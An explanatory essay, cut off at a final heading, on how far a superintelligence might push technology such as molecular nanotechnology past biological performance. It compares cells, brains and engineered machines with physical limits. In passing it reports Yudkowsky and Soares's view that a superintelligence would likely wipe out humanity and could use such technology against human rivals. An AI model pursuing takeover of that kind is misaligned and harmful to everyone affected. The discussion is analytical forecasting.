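# How far superintelligence could take technology beyond biology, and how confidently this can be forecast

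## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines the size of large molecules would build products to a plan that specifies the position of every atom. Nobody has built such machines. Living cells come closest. They contain a great variety of molecular machines, which use food or sunlight to produce more cells. Since the early 1980s, some engineers and futurists have argued that people could one day design molecular machines from stronger materials, and that these would far outperform the ones in cells.

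Writers on artificial intelligence have added a second idea by asking what would happen if the designer were a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Some conclude that it would quickly develop molecular nanotechnology, or something at least as powerful, while humanity might need decades or centuries to do so. Critics dispute the chemistry and the speed, and some doubt that anyone can predict much about machines and minds that do not yet exist.

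### What the proponents say

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, make the case at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with the molecular machines inside cells, such as kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres and carries cargo, and then turn to algae. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and a population can double in less than a day. Microscopic factories that copy themselves therefore already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an existence proof, meaning a working example that shows a kind of machine is possible.

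They then treat biology as a lower bound on what technology can achieve. Living things show that a level of performance is attainable, and the best attainable design may exceed it. Human engineering already outperforms living things in some respects. By their figures, aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. They expect engineering to surpass biology at the molecular scale too, because proteins keep their shape through weak attractions, while a material like diamond is a dense lattice of strong bonds. As an example of what might be possible, they cite *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler analysed machines that would build stiff solids by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. In this literature, a nanofactory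 is a factory of such machines that can also build more nanofactories.

In the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work all this out, because they think the engineering looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and do not expect the testing phase to be long. The result would be systems that are "to cells what airplanes are to birds". They caution that physics may permit a technology that the first smarter-than-human AIs could not build. Their main argument also does not need this technology, and the takeover story in the book avoids giving the AI any general ability to do atomically precise manufacturing. That kind of manufacturing means making products at useful scale to a design that specifies the position of every atom.

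Elsewhere in the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* concedes that the particular technologies a superintelligence would use are hard to predict, but calls it "an easier call" that the superintelligence would run close to the physical limits. A physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a given function, whoever the designer is.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress. She expects that once a vast population of superhuman AI agents exists, they will invent technologies, including their own successors, much faster than people could. A year or two into that process, she expects them to arrive at things like "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In an interview with 80,000 Hours she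 gave a looser estimate, saying there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

### Atoms, bonds and heat

Readers need only a few quantities to follow the chemistry behind the comparison of protein with diamond. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the length of four metal atoms in a row. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has around 10,000 atoms. A red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across and contains about 280 million haemoglobin molecules.

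In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons, as neighbouring carbon atoms do in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares put the strength of a carbon-carbon bond at about half an attojoule, or roughly 3 electronvolts (eV). Weaker, noncovalent forces include hydrogen bonds, the van der Waals forces that make all molecules slightly sticky, and the hydrophobic effect, which drives oily parts of a molecule together in water. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the forces that fold proteins as at least ten times weaker than a covalent bond, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

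The difference matters because of heat. At room temperature, molecules constantly jostle one another, and the energy scale of this motion, written kT, is about 0.026 eV. The chance that a random jolt supplies an energy E falls off roughly as exp(−E/kT). For a carbon-carbon bond, E/kT is about 120 and the chance is around one in 10⁵². Molecules vibrate some 10¹³ times a second, so on this crude estimate a bond in diamond would last many times the present age of the universe. For an attraction one tenth as strong, the ratio is 12 and the chance is about one in a hundred thousand, so an isolated contact of that kind would break tens of millions of times a second.

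Proteins survive this because many weak contacts act together. A protein is a chain, typically of some hundreds of amino acids (small molecules of ten to twenty-five atoms each). Covalent bonds link the chain, and the weak forces only fold it into its working shape. That shape is stable by only a thin margin, though. In a 1988 note to *Molecular engineering* (1981), the first journal article on molecular nanotechnology, Drexler gave the stability of typical small natural proteins as 4 to 9 kilocalories per mole. That is 0.2 to 0.4 eV for the whole folded molecule, and the top of that range is about an eighth of the energy of one carbon-carbon bond. A protein that chemists had designed from scratch reached 22 kilocalories per mole, close to 1 eV.

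The same weak attractions also let a cell's parts assemble in solution without anybody placing them, so their weakness doesn't by itself show that cells use bad material. The strength of a solid also depends on more than the strength of its individual bonds. The covalent bonds in lignin, the polymer that stiffens wood, are individually nearly as strong as those in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute most of the gap between the two materials to how densely and regularly the bonds are packed.

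Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are the part of the cell that most resembles a programmable factory. A strand of messenger RNA, copied from a gene, runs through the ribosome. Each group of three letters on the strand stands for one of about twenty amino acids. Smaller RNA molecules deliver the matching amino acid, and the ribosome joins it to the growing chain. The same ribosome can make a different protein when given a different strand. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some proteins are enzymes, which speed up and steer other chemical reactions. Cells use enzymes to produce other materials, including bone and wood.

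### From Feynman's lecture to the literature on AI risk

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* on 29 December 1959 and published it the next year. He set aside how to do the things he described and asked only whether the laws of physics forbid them. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit, he calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He could be fairly sure that 100 atoms was enough, because DNA stores a bit in about 50. Near the end he asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked. He added that the arrangement has to be chemically stable, a condition that enthusiasts sometimes drop. His suggestions for manufacture were tentative. One was to use remote-controlled hands to make hands a quarter their size, which would then make even smaller ones. He warned that at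 small scales the parts would stick together.

Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative* notes that the scientific literature hardly mentioned Feynman's lecture until the 1980s, so its reputation as the origin of the field owes much to hindsight.

In 1981 Drexler, then at a space systems laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed building up from molecules instead of using large machines to make successively smaller ones. Cells already contain tools with atomic precision, so engineers could start by learning to design proteins. They would then build protein devices that hold reactive molecules in position, and use those devices to make a second generation of machines from compact covalent solids that could work outside water. Drexler argued that this was feasible even though chemists at the time could not predict how a natural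 protein folds, because designing a protein that folds predictably is an easier problem. A protein of 1,000 amino acids can have any of some 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ of them folded predictably, an engineer would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

He acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy with existing molecules and machines, without mathematical proof, and he twice warned against underestimating the time and effort involved. He thought a critic who rejected the argument would have to hold that protein design will remain infeasible, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation.

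*Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the idea to general readers. It described the molecular assembler, a device that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, compares to both an industrial robot and the ribosome. In *De novo protein design space extends far beyond biology*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the field, traces Drexler's use of the word "nanotechnology" to the same year. The book's later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, has a chapter on thinking machines and another on "engines of destruction", so nanotechnology was linked with AI and catastrophe before the current debate. *Nanosystems* followed in 1992 and replaced the 1981 paper's analogies with calculations. It is the main work of exploratory engineering, which establishes what known physics permits by analyzing designs that nobody can yet build.

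Writers concerned with AI risk then adopted the idea and changed its role. AI Impacts' *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* treats nanofactories as something that might arrive before human-level AI and change the world that AI enters, for instance through cheap goods or new weapons. In the more recent argument, AI comes first and brings about the new technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares give nanotechnology as an example of what a superintelligence could invent and then use against human or AI rivals.

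### Five questions inside one claim

Epoch AI divides Cotra's argument in two: AI gets very much better, and the better AI then builds the technology. Its essay finds the first half plausible and complains that almost nobody works on the second, even though a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe whoever the developer is. The second half needs dividing further, because people who argue about it are often answering different questions:

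1. Does physics allow such machines?
2. Does a route lead to them from present tools?
3. Could a superintelligence find that route?
4. How long would it take?
5. How well can anyone know the answers beforehand?

Human flight before 1903 shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Birds had settled the first question, at least to the extent of showing that something heavier than air can fly. The second stayed open for centuries. Inventors tried many designs that could not work, and as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, the failures showed only that working designs were hard to find. George Cayley sketched a fixed wing with a separate means of propulsion in 1799, but no engine of his day was light enough to power it. As for timing, Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur was among the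 best-informed people in the world on the subject in 1901 and was working on the problem himself, yet his estimate was too long by a factor of more than twenty.

Flight is a favorable example because it succeeded. Looking back at successes leaves out any machine that physics permits but nobody ever finds a way to build.

For molecular machines, the cell is an existence proof only that self-copying factories can work at the scale of a micron, in water, with soft and constantly jostling parts. Showing that a factory of stiff covalent parts would work takes a separate argument from physics and chemistry. Biology also sets a lower bound on what technology can achieve, but a lower bound does not show how far technology could exceed it. The room for improvement could be large for some functions and almost none for others.

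Even people who take the goal seriously disagree about how to reach it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes "soft" pathways, such as folding DNA into chosen shapes in solution, from "hard" ones, in which a microscope's tip moves individual atoms. It lists Drexler among those who think the soft pathway is more likely to yield progress.

The proponents' confidence drops as they go down the list. Yudkowsky and Soares find it almost certain that genomes could give rise to tiny devices able to manipulate single atoms, but it is only their "best guess" that a superintelligence could master the whole technology, and do so without long testing. Drexler's side of the field made a similar distinction early on. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* holds that scientists could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology, though not built it, using knowledge that was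 already forty years old at the time of writing. A companion chapter, *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, calls the timetable unpredictable because it depends on what people decide to work on. If that is right, the first question may be answerable long before the fourth, and good evidence about what physics allows should do little to narrow a forecaster's dates.

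## How close living things come to physical limits

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". This holds up well for strength, but for energy efficiency it depends on the part of the organism. In the same text they call biology's molecular rotors "incredibly thermodynamically efficient", and measurements support this. The room for improvement therefore varies by function. No designer could improve on a cell by more than a few per cent at some functions, while at others engineers surpassed the best organisms long ago.

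### Motors, enzymes and eyes

Cells carry energy in a small molecule called ATP, most of which is made by a rotary machine called ATP synthase. Protons flowing through a membrane turn its rotor, and each of its three catalytic sites makes one ATP per turn. In the late 1990s, Japanese experimenters ran the catalytic part backwards, so that it spun by consuming ATP. They attached a long filament to the shaft and calculated a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres from the drag of water on the filament. Each ATP drives a third of a turn (2.09 radians), so it does about 84 piconewton-nanometres of work, or 8.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Splitting one ATP in a cell releases roughly 20 kT, or 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at body temperature, so within the error of such measurements the motor converts almost all of the energy into work.

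The motor reaches this efficiency only when it turns slowly against a load, as any motor does. A redesigned one might run faster or survive boiling, but it could not get noticeably more work out of each ATP. Its efficiency therefore cannot be improved by anything like the factor by which an aircraft's payload exceeds a bird's.

Diffusion through water limits how fast an enzyme can work, because the enzyme must meet a molecule before transforming it. The rate constant for two small spheres meeting is 4πDR, where D is how fast they diffuse relative to each other and R is the distance between their centres when they touch. With D around 10⁻⁹ square metres per second and R around a nanometre, the rate constant is nearly 10¹⁰ per molar per second. (A solution is one molar when it holds one mole, 6 × 10²³ molecules, per litre.) The active site covers only a small patch of the enzyme's surface,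 which lowers the limit in practice to between 10⁸ and 10⁹. A few enzymes reach it, including the one that breaks down the neurotransmitter acetylcholine at nerve junctions.

Enzymes that work near the diffusion limit are exceptions. In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (2011), Arren Bar-Even and colleagues collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes and found a typical catalytic efficiency near 10⁵ per molar per second, a thousand to ten thousand times below that limit. The typical enzyme completes about ten reactions a second even when its raw material is plentiful. Enzymes of secondary metabolism, which make compounds such as pigments and toxins, averaged about thirty times slower than those in the cell's central pathways. Bar-Even and colleagues took this as a sign that weak selection leaves many enzymes slow, though they also found that the chemistry of the molecule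 being processed matters. The diffusion limit is only an upper bound, since some reactions may be too hard for any catalyst to complete at every encounter.

How close the eye comes to the physical limit depends on whether one considers a single rod cell or the whole eye. A rod cell in the retina gives a measurable electrical response to a single photon, the least light any detector can respond to. But by the classic estimate, only about one in ten of the photons that reach the front of the eye triggers a rod. The rest reflect, scatter or pass through. Superconducting detectors register more than nine in ten, though they work at a few degrees above absolute zero.

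### A bacterium's sense of smell

For decades, biophysicists cited bacterial chemical sensing as a case of evolution reaching a physical limit. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past and delays its next tumble if conditions are improving. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell asked how accurately any device of that size could measure a concentration. Molecules arrive at random, so a count of N arrivals has an error of about √N. During a time T, a cell of radius a receives a number of molecules proportional to DacT, where c is their concentration and D their diffusion coefficient, so its relative error cannot fall much below 1/√(DacT). Berg and Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. In *Physical limits to biochemical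 signaling*, Bialek and Setayeshgar extended the argument to signals inside the cell and judged that experiments were consistent with performance approaching the limits there too.

Direct measurement has overturned this for *E. coli*. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information the arriving molecules carry about the changing concentration. They then measured how much of that information is retained in the activity of CheA, the enzyme inside the cell that controls tumbling. For this measurement, they tracked swimming cells and used fluorescent labels to record the enzyme's responses in individual cells as they raised and lowered the concentration of the amino acid aspartate in steps.

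Their result is easy to retrace. In a shallow gradient the fraction of the available information that the cell keeps is

η = 1 / (1 + √(γᵣ/γₐ))²

where γᵣ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the arriving molecules and γₐ that of the enzyme's activity. At a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 aspartate molecules reach the sensor every second. Putting in the measured swimming speeds, response strength and internal noise gives a γᵣ about 53 times γₐ, and η comes out near 1.5 per cent. Mattingly and colleagues report a peak of 1.4 per cent at this concentration, with lower values above and below it. Noise in the cell's own signalling chemistry swamps the noise of molecular arrival. In the steepest gradient they considered the figure rises to about 10 per cent, mostly because a steep gradient is easy to read and extra precision adds little.

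Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, points out that the bacterium may suffer little from using a hundred times less information than physics allows. In simulations, an ideal cell that used every molecule's arrival climbed the gradient only a few times faster than the real one. Other researchers have argued that the bacterium's strategy secures the best worst-case food supply across many environments. If so, precision in one laboratory gradient is the wrong measure of its performance. Endres also wants more detailed simulations, because the result relies more on information theory than on an independent mechanical model of the cell. The limit itself is not in doubt, and experimenters have claimed that one marine bacterium approaches it.

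### How fast a cell can copy itself

*E. coli* in rich broth divides about every 20 minutes, and the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in under ten. If food didn't run out long before then, one cell doubling every 20 minutes would have 2⁷² descendants after a day, with a dry mass of around 1,400 tonnes. *If Anyone Builds It* says the self-copying factories in Drexler's *Nanosystems* would double about once an hour, and describes his figures as deliberately conservative.

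Does physics set a minimum cost for copying? England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived one from a strengthened form of the second law of thermodynamics. The less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it must produce:

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(p_forward / p_reverse)

Here Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k. The reverse of cell division is one of two bacteria turning back into the food it came from. Nobody can compute the probability of this, but England reasoned that it must be smaller than the chance of water breaking all the peptide bonds (the links in protein chains) in the cell. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years. The other cell must also end up no further along than when it started. This would most likely happen if it divided early and its daughter fell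 apart too, which doubles the exponent. The minimum heat is 42 kT per peptide bond. Real *E. coli* give off 220 kT per bond, less than six times as much.

MIT News reported this as showing that bacterial replication is nearly as efficient as possible. The number is less certain than that report suggests. An earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), used a simpler model of the disintegration and put the ratio below three.

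The underlying physics has been better received than England's use of it. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived his relation another way and found it suitable for his purpose. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but denies that it ties growth to durability. If replicators could decay into their raw materials at a steady rate per individual, the laws of thermodynamics would require those materials to assemble spontaneously at a matching rate. The process would then no longer be replication, because copies would appear without parents. Real replicators decay into different waste products, and the speed of that decay has no fixed relation to the energy dissipated in copying.

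One of his counterexamples is a self-copying RNA molecule that England had treated as operating close to its limit. England used a breakdown time of about four years, which is how long water takes to cut RNA, but the true reverse of the copying reaction can take as little as a minute per unit when one of its by-products is abundant. Another is *E. coli*, whose observed death rate is about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Putting that rate into England's growth formula gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT for the entire bacterium, and one ATP supplies more than twice that. The bacterium actually dissipates about 50 billion times the minimum, so a bound of this kind is no use to an engineer.

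England's factor of six holds only if total disintegration by water is more likely than a true reversal. Kolchinsky thinks such intuitions deserve caution when the probabilities are around e to the minus 67 billion. The factor also describes heat, not speed. England says that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat, and that the slow steps of its chemistry are probably a much tighter constraint.

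A cell that relies on ribosomes cannot double in less than about six minutes, because a ribosome needs that long to make the protein for another ribosome. The proteins of a bacterial ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome adds around 20 a second. This limit is specific to the ribosome, and nobody has shown what the limit would be for the best possible protein-making machine.

### The brain and the cost of erasing a bit

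Computation has a well-defined physical minimum, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Picture a box holding a single gas molecule, which stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. To erase the bit is to put the molecule on the left regardless of where it began. One way is to let it roam the whole box and then push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume slowly takes work equal to

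∫ (kT/V) dV from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

The molecule ends with the same energy it began with, so all of this work leaves as heat. At body temperature kT is 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules and ln 2 is 0.69, so the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or a little under 0.02 eV. No piston design can beat this limit, because erasure halves the number of states the memory might be in, and the entropy the memory loses must pass to its surroundings. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, in which a computation never erases anything and so could be run backwards.

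A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Rough estimates put its synapses, the junctions between neurons, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signalling events a second, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event. That is around ten million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Yudkowsky has claimed that the gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limit is a factor of about a million.

Jacob Cannell's post *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the practical limits. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, summarises the claim as placing the brain on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy use and memory bandwidth, where no design could improve one without sacrificing some of another. Cannell's case rests on the energy needed for one synaptic event. A bit that uses only 0.02 eV flips at random almost half the time, and a reliable one needs about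 1 eV. A synapse performs something like an analog multiplication rather than a bit flip, and Cannell estimates that an equivalent 8-bit operation on noisy physical signals takes about 6,000 eV. The result then has to travel along a wire that loses energy with distance, and in his analysis this wiring accounts for most of the energy used.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes every step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit must store 1 eV, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A computer can also multiply digitally rather than by analog means, and the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers this way and discard them is less than 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's 6,000 eV. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data without using any energy. Superconducting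 wires already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell replied that he had meant conventional irreversible computers, which people know how to build and which he takes the brain to be. In these computers, the bit's energy turns to heat and the wires dissipate energy. He regards optical links as too bulky for short connections on a chip. He noted that hardly anyone works on reversible computers, which may never be practical at room temperature. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" implied more than this, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

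Cannell holds the kind of logic, the wiring and the temperature fixed, while his critics hold only the laws of physics fixed. The critics are right that the brain is very far from the physical limit. But their figure of 0.32 eV covers only the discarded inputs, and a circuit can reach it only if every intermediate step is reversible. No one has built a useful processor that works this way, so although the millionfold gap exists in physics, it is unproven that engineering can close it.

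Cannell mainly wanted to rebut a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and improves by many orders of magnitude on the chips it already has. The energy limit is only partly relevant to that scenario. A critic pointed out that better code does not change the efficiency of hardware, and that an AI could use more chips. Cannell answered that making them takes time. Both points are fair. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so even if engineers never beat the brain's efficiency per operation, total computing power could still far exceed one brain's. That would require large amounts of electricity and construction.

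### Where engineering is far ahead

The table puts these cases next to the ones in which the living record is weakest.

| Function | Best biological figure | Best engineered figure | Physical limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning supplied energy into motion | close to 100% (ATP synthase's motor, turning slowly) | about 99% (large electric motors) | 100% | textbook values |
| Catalysis, per molar per second | 10⁸ to 10⁹; typical enzyme 10⁵ | around 10⁶ (designed enzymes) | 10⁸ to 10⁹, set by diffusion | Bar-Even and colleagues for the typical enzyme; otherwise textbook values |
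| Detecting faint light | one photon per rod; about 10% of arriving photons used | over 90% of photons | every photon | textbook values |
| Sensing a shallow chemical gradient | about 1% of available information (*E. coli*) | no comparable machine | all the information in molecular arrivals | Mattingly and colleagues |
| Self-copying from raw materials | 20 minutes (*E. coli*); under 10 (*V. natriegens*) | no single machine does this | unknown; the heat bound is in dispute | England; Kolchinsky; textbook value for *V. natriegens* |
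| Energy per computing step | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ J per synaptic event | roughly 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² J per arithmetic operation | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit | arithmetic from textbook values |
| Capturing sunlight | about 4% (best crops) | 27% (silicon); about 47% (stacked cells, concentrated light) | about 33% for a simple cell; about 87% for any design | textbook values |
| Speed of a signal | about 120 m/s (fastest nerves) | 200,000,000 m/s (optical fibre) | 300,000,000 m/s | textbook values |
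| Tensile strength | 1 to 2 GPa (spider silk); about 5 GPa (limpet teeth) | 3 GPa (steel wire); 7 GPa (carbon fibre) | around 100 GPa (flawless carbon lattices such as diamond) | textbook values |
| Payload in flight | several kilograms (eagles) | about 250 tonnes | no sharp limit | textbook values |
| Speed in level flight | about 110 km/h (swifts) | about 3,500 km/h (jet aircraft) | no sharp limit; drag and heating rise with speed | textbook values |

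The largest gap is in signalling, where light in glass travels more than a million times faster than a nerve pulse. Unlike a wire, a nerve regenerates the pulse along the way by letting ions through its membrane, which takes time at every stage. No adjustment of the ion channels would bring the pulse anywhere near the speed of light in glass, so an animal would need a different kind of cable to close the gap.

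Biological materials come closer to engineered ones in strength than the usual comparison of flesh with steel suggests. Spider silk has about a sixth of steel's density, so for its weight it is about twice as strong as the best steel wire. It also absorbs far more energy before breaking than either steel or carbon fibre. Limpet teeth, which contain fine fibres of an iron mineral, are stronger than steel wire. Carbon fibre is stronger for its weight than either silk or limpet teeth, and a flawless carbon lattice would be more than ten times stronger than carbon fibre.

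That last step exists only in tiny samples, because large pieces always have flaws and a single flaw is enough to start a crack. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It* that diamond's regularity makes it fragile and that materials involve trade-offs, but they argue that natural selection is nowhere near the limits of what those trade-offs allow. Their case is stronger than the opposing one for stiffness and hardness, but silk is a reason to doubt it for toughness.

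Photosynthesis as a whole falls far short of physical limits, but some of its stages are much more efficient than others. When chlorophyll absorbs a photon, the plant almost always separates an electric charge, so the first step is about as good as it could be. But leaves cannot use about half of the energy in sunlight because its wavelengths are wrong for them, and the chemistry that turns carbon dioxide into sugar wastes much of the rest. Plant physiologists estimate that this machinery can store at most 5 or 6 per cent of the energy in sunlight. The best crops are not far below that ceiling, so they are held back by the way plants are built.

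### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison between a solar cell's 27 per cent efficiency and a crop's 4 per cent must account for storage, because the plant produces fuel that keeps, whereas the cell's electricity must be used at once. An engineer could use the electricity to split water and store the hydrogen, losing perhaps 30 per cent of the energy. That would leave the engineered system with an efficiency of about 19 per cent, still almost five times the crop's figure.

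Birds compare better with aircraft when range, repair and manufacture are counted. In October 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, fuelled by fat it had put on beforehand. Few airliners fly further without refuelling. A godwit weighs less than a kilogram at the end of such a trip, then finds its own food and flies back months later. It also grows from an egg in one summer. An aircraft cannot heal a cracked wing, and building one depends on mines, smelters and a worldwide supply of parts. Making carbon fibre requires furnaces above 1,000 °C, while birds grow feathers at about 40 °C from the food they eat.

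If the comparison includes what it takes to make the machine, a living thing should be compared with the whole industrial economy, because only the whole economy can turn ore, air and sunlight into more of itself. Biology is far better at copying itself than anything people have built. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes, about 600,000 times faster.

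Organisms also face constraints that a designed machine could avoid. England notes that a bacterium senses its surroundings and adapts to a wide range of them, so it shouldn't be expected to be perfect in any single one. A machine could run on one purified feedstock in one controlled tank. It also wouldn't need an unbroken line of working ancestors, a requirement that may explain many of the gaps between organisms and physical limits. Some proposed designs have extra constraints, though. The artificial red blood cell that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *If Anyone Builds It* has to run on the glucose in a patient's blood.

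How strictly to compare machines with living things depends on the claim being tested. An AI with access to ordinary factories could benefit from every engineered lead in the table without any machine copying itself, so comparing a jet with a swift is reasonable in that case. A nanofactory is a harder case because a single device would have to be strong, fast and self-copying, whereas every large engineered lead in the table belongs to a machine that a separate, much bigger factory made. Its designers cannot add diamond's strength to a bacterium's doubling time and an electric motor's efficiency, because those figures come from different things built in different ways.

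## Why evolution would leave better designs unreached

After more than three billion years of evolution, living things still fall far short of physical limits at some functions. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to limits of natural selection. Selection pressure is limited, evolution proceeds by small changes to existing organisms, and changes that help only when several occur together are hard to evolve. If they are right, the absence of diamond skeletons in nature is weak evidence that diamond machinery is impossible.

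### How fast a good mutation spreads

Population genetics can put numbers on the first of these limits. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, so that s = 0.03 is a 3 per cent advantage. It starts in a single individual, and most such mutations die out by bad luck. If the number of offspring varies at random around its average, the chance p that the mutation escapes this fate satisfies

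1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

because a family line dies out only if the lines of all the children die out. When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. A 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, or reaching fixation. The other 94 times in 100, the improvement is lost.

A mutation that survives the early generations then spreads steadily. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. It has to rise from about 1/N to about N, where N is the size of the population, so it must grow by a factor of N² in all. That takes

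2 ln N / s generations.

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage (s = 0.03) takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 921 to spread through a population of a million. Yudkowsky and Soares give 2,763 generations for the larger population, but that is the figure for a 1 per cent advantage, which *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) used in the original example. The error makes population size look far more important than it is. Making the population ten times larger adds a fifth to the time, while cutting the advantage to a third triples it.

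The wait for the mutation can last longer than its spread. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky assumes an error rate of one in 10⁸ per DNA letter per generation, so a population of a million produces any particular one-letter change about once in a hundred generations. Each time the mutation appears, it has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, so it must appear about 17 times, which takes some 1,700 generations. At 25 years per generation, the wait and the spread together take about 65,000 years.

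Very small improvements hardly register with selection at all. A reader of the essay's 2011 repost pointed out that 2s is an approximation for small advantages in very large populations, and gave the fuller formula:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

By this formula, a mutation with an advantage of one part in a million has about a 6 in a million chance of fixation in a population of 100,000. The chance for a mutation with no effect is 5 in a million, so selection has little influence on whether such a small improvement becomes fixed.

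Selection also has to preserve earlier improvements. If copying errors add ten copies of a harmful mutation to a population in each generation, then on average carriers must fail to pass on ten copies to keep the mutation from becoming more common. Sexual reproduction makes this easier because one individual can inherit many harmful mutations and remove them all by failing to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares use this demand on selection to explain why humans lost many of the smell genes that other primates still have, arguing that selection was favoring intelligence instead of preserving those genes. Smell may also simply have mattered less to our ancestors.

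The argument from slowness applies much better to giraffes than to microbes. One animal's gut commonly holds a trillion bacteria. With one copying error per 10¹⁰ letters, a population of that size produces every possible one-letter change about a hundred times per generation. A 3 per cent improvement then takes some 1,800 generations to spread, or five years at one division a day, and bacteria have had billions of years. Slowness therefore cannot explain much about the molecular machinery that all cells share, and the near-perfect efficiency of ATP synthase is what we would expect from a part that old. The case for unreached designs at the molecular scale must rest on the other two limits.

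### Changes that pay only together

Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also have gene A, and does nothing for the rest. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1 per cent. Once every animal has A, that chance is 10 per cent. In practice, A has to spread for some other reason before B can.

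The odds fall quickly as the number of parts grows. If a useful mechanism needs five genes and one individual in ten has each of them, only one in 100,000 has all five. Reproduction then usually breaks up the set, because a parent with a single copy of each gene, on five different chromosomes, has a one in 32 chance of passing all five to a given child. The mechanism could therefore greatly benefit the few animals that have it and still never become common.

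Bacteria escape the second problem because a dividing cell passes on its genes as a set, but the set must first arise. At an error rate of one in 10¹⁰ letters copied, the chance that a single division makes four specified changes at once is one in 10⁴⁰. By rough estimates, the world's bacteria produce around 10³⁰ new cells a year, or about 10⁴⁰ over the history of life. Four specified changes might therefore have occurred in the same division about once, and five almost certainly never have.

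These odds hold only where every intermediate stage is useless or harmful and soon disappears. But intermediate stages can survive in several ways. A cell can carry a spare copy of a gene, which is free to change while the original does its job. A harmless change can linger until a second one makes it valuable. A part can also evolve for one purpose and end up serving another. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that complex machines evolve whenever each step brings some benefit. Evolution can't reach a design that no such chain of steps leads to, but it is hard to be sure that a given design is unreachable.

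### The giraffe's nerve

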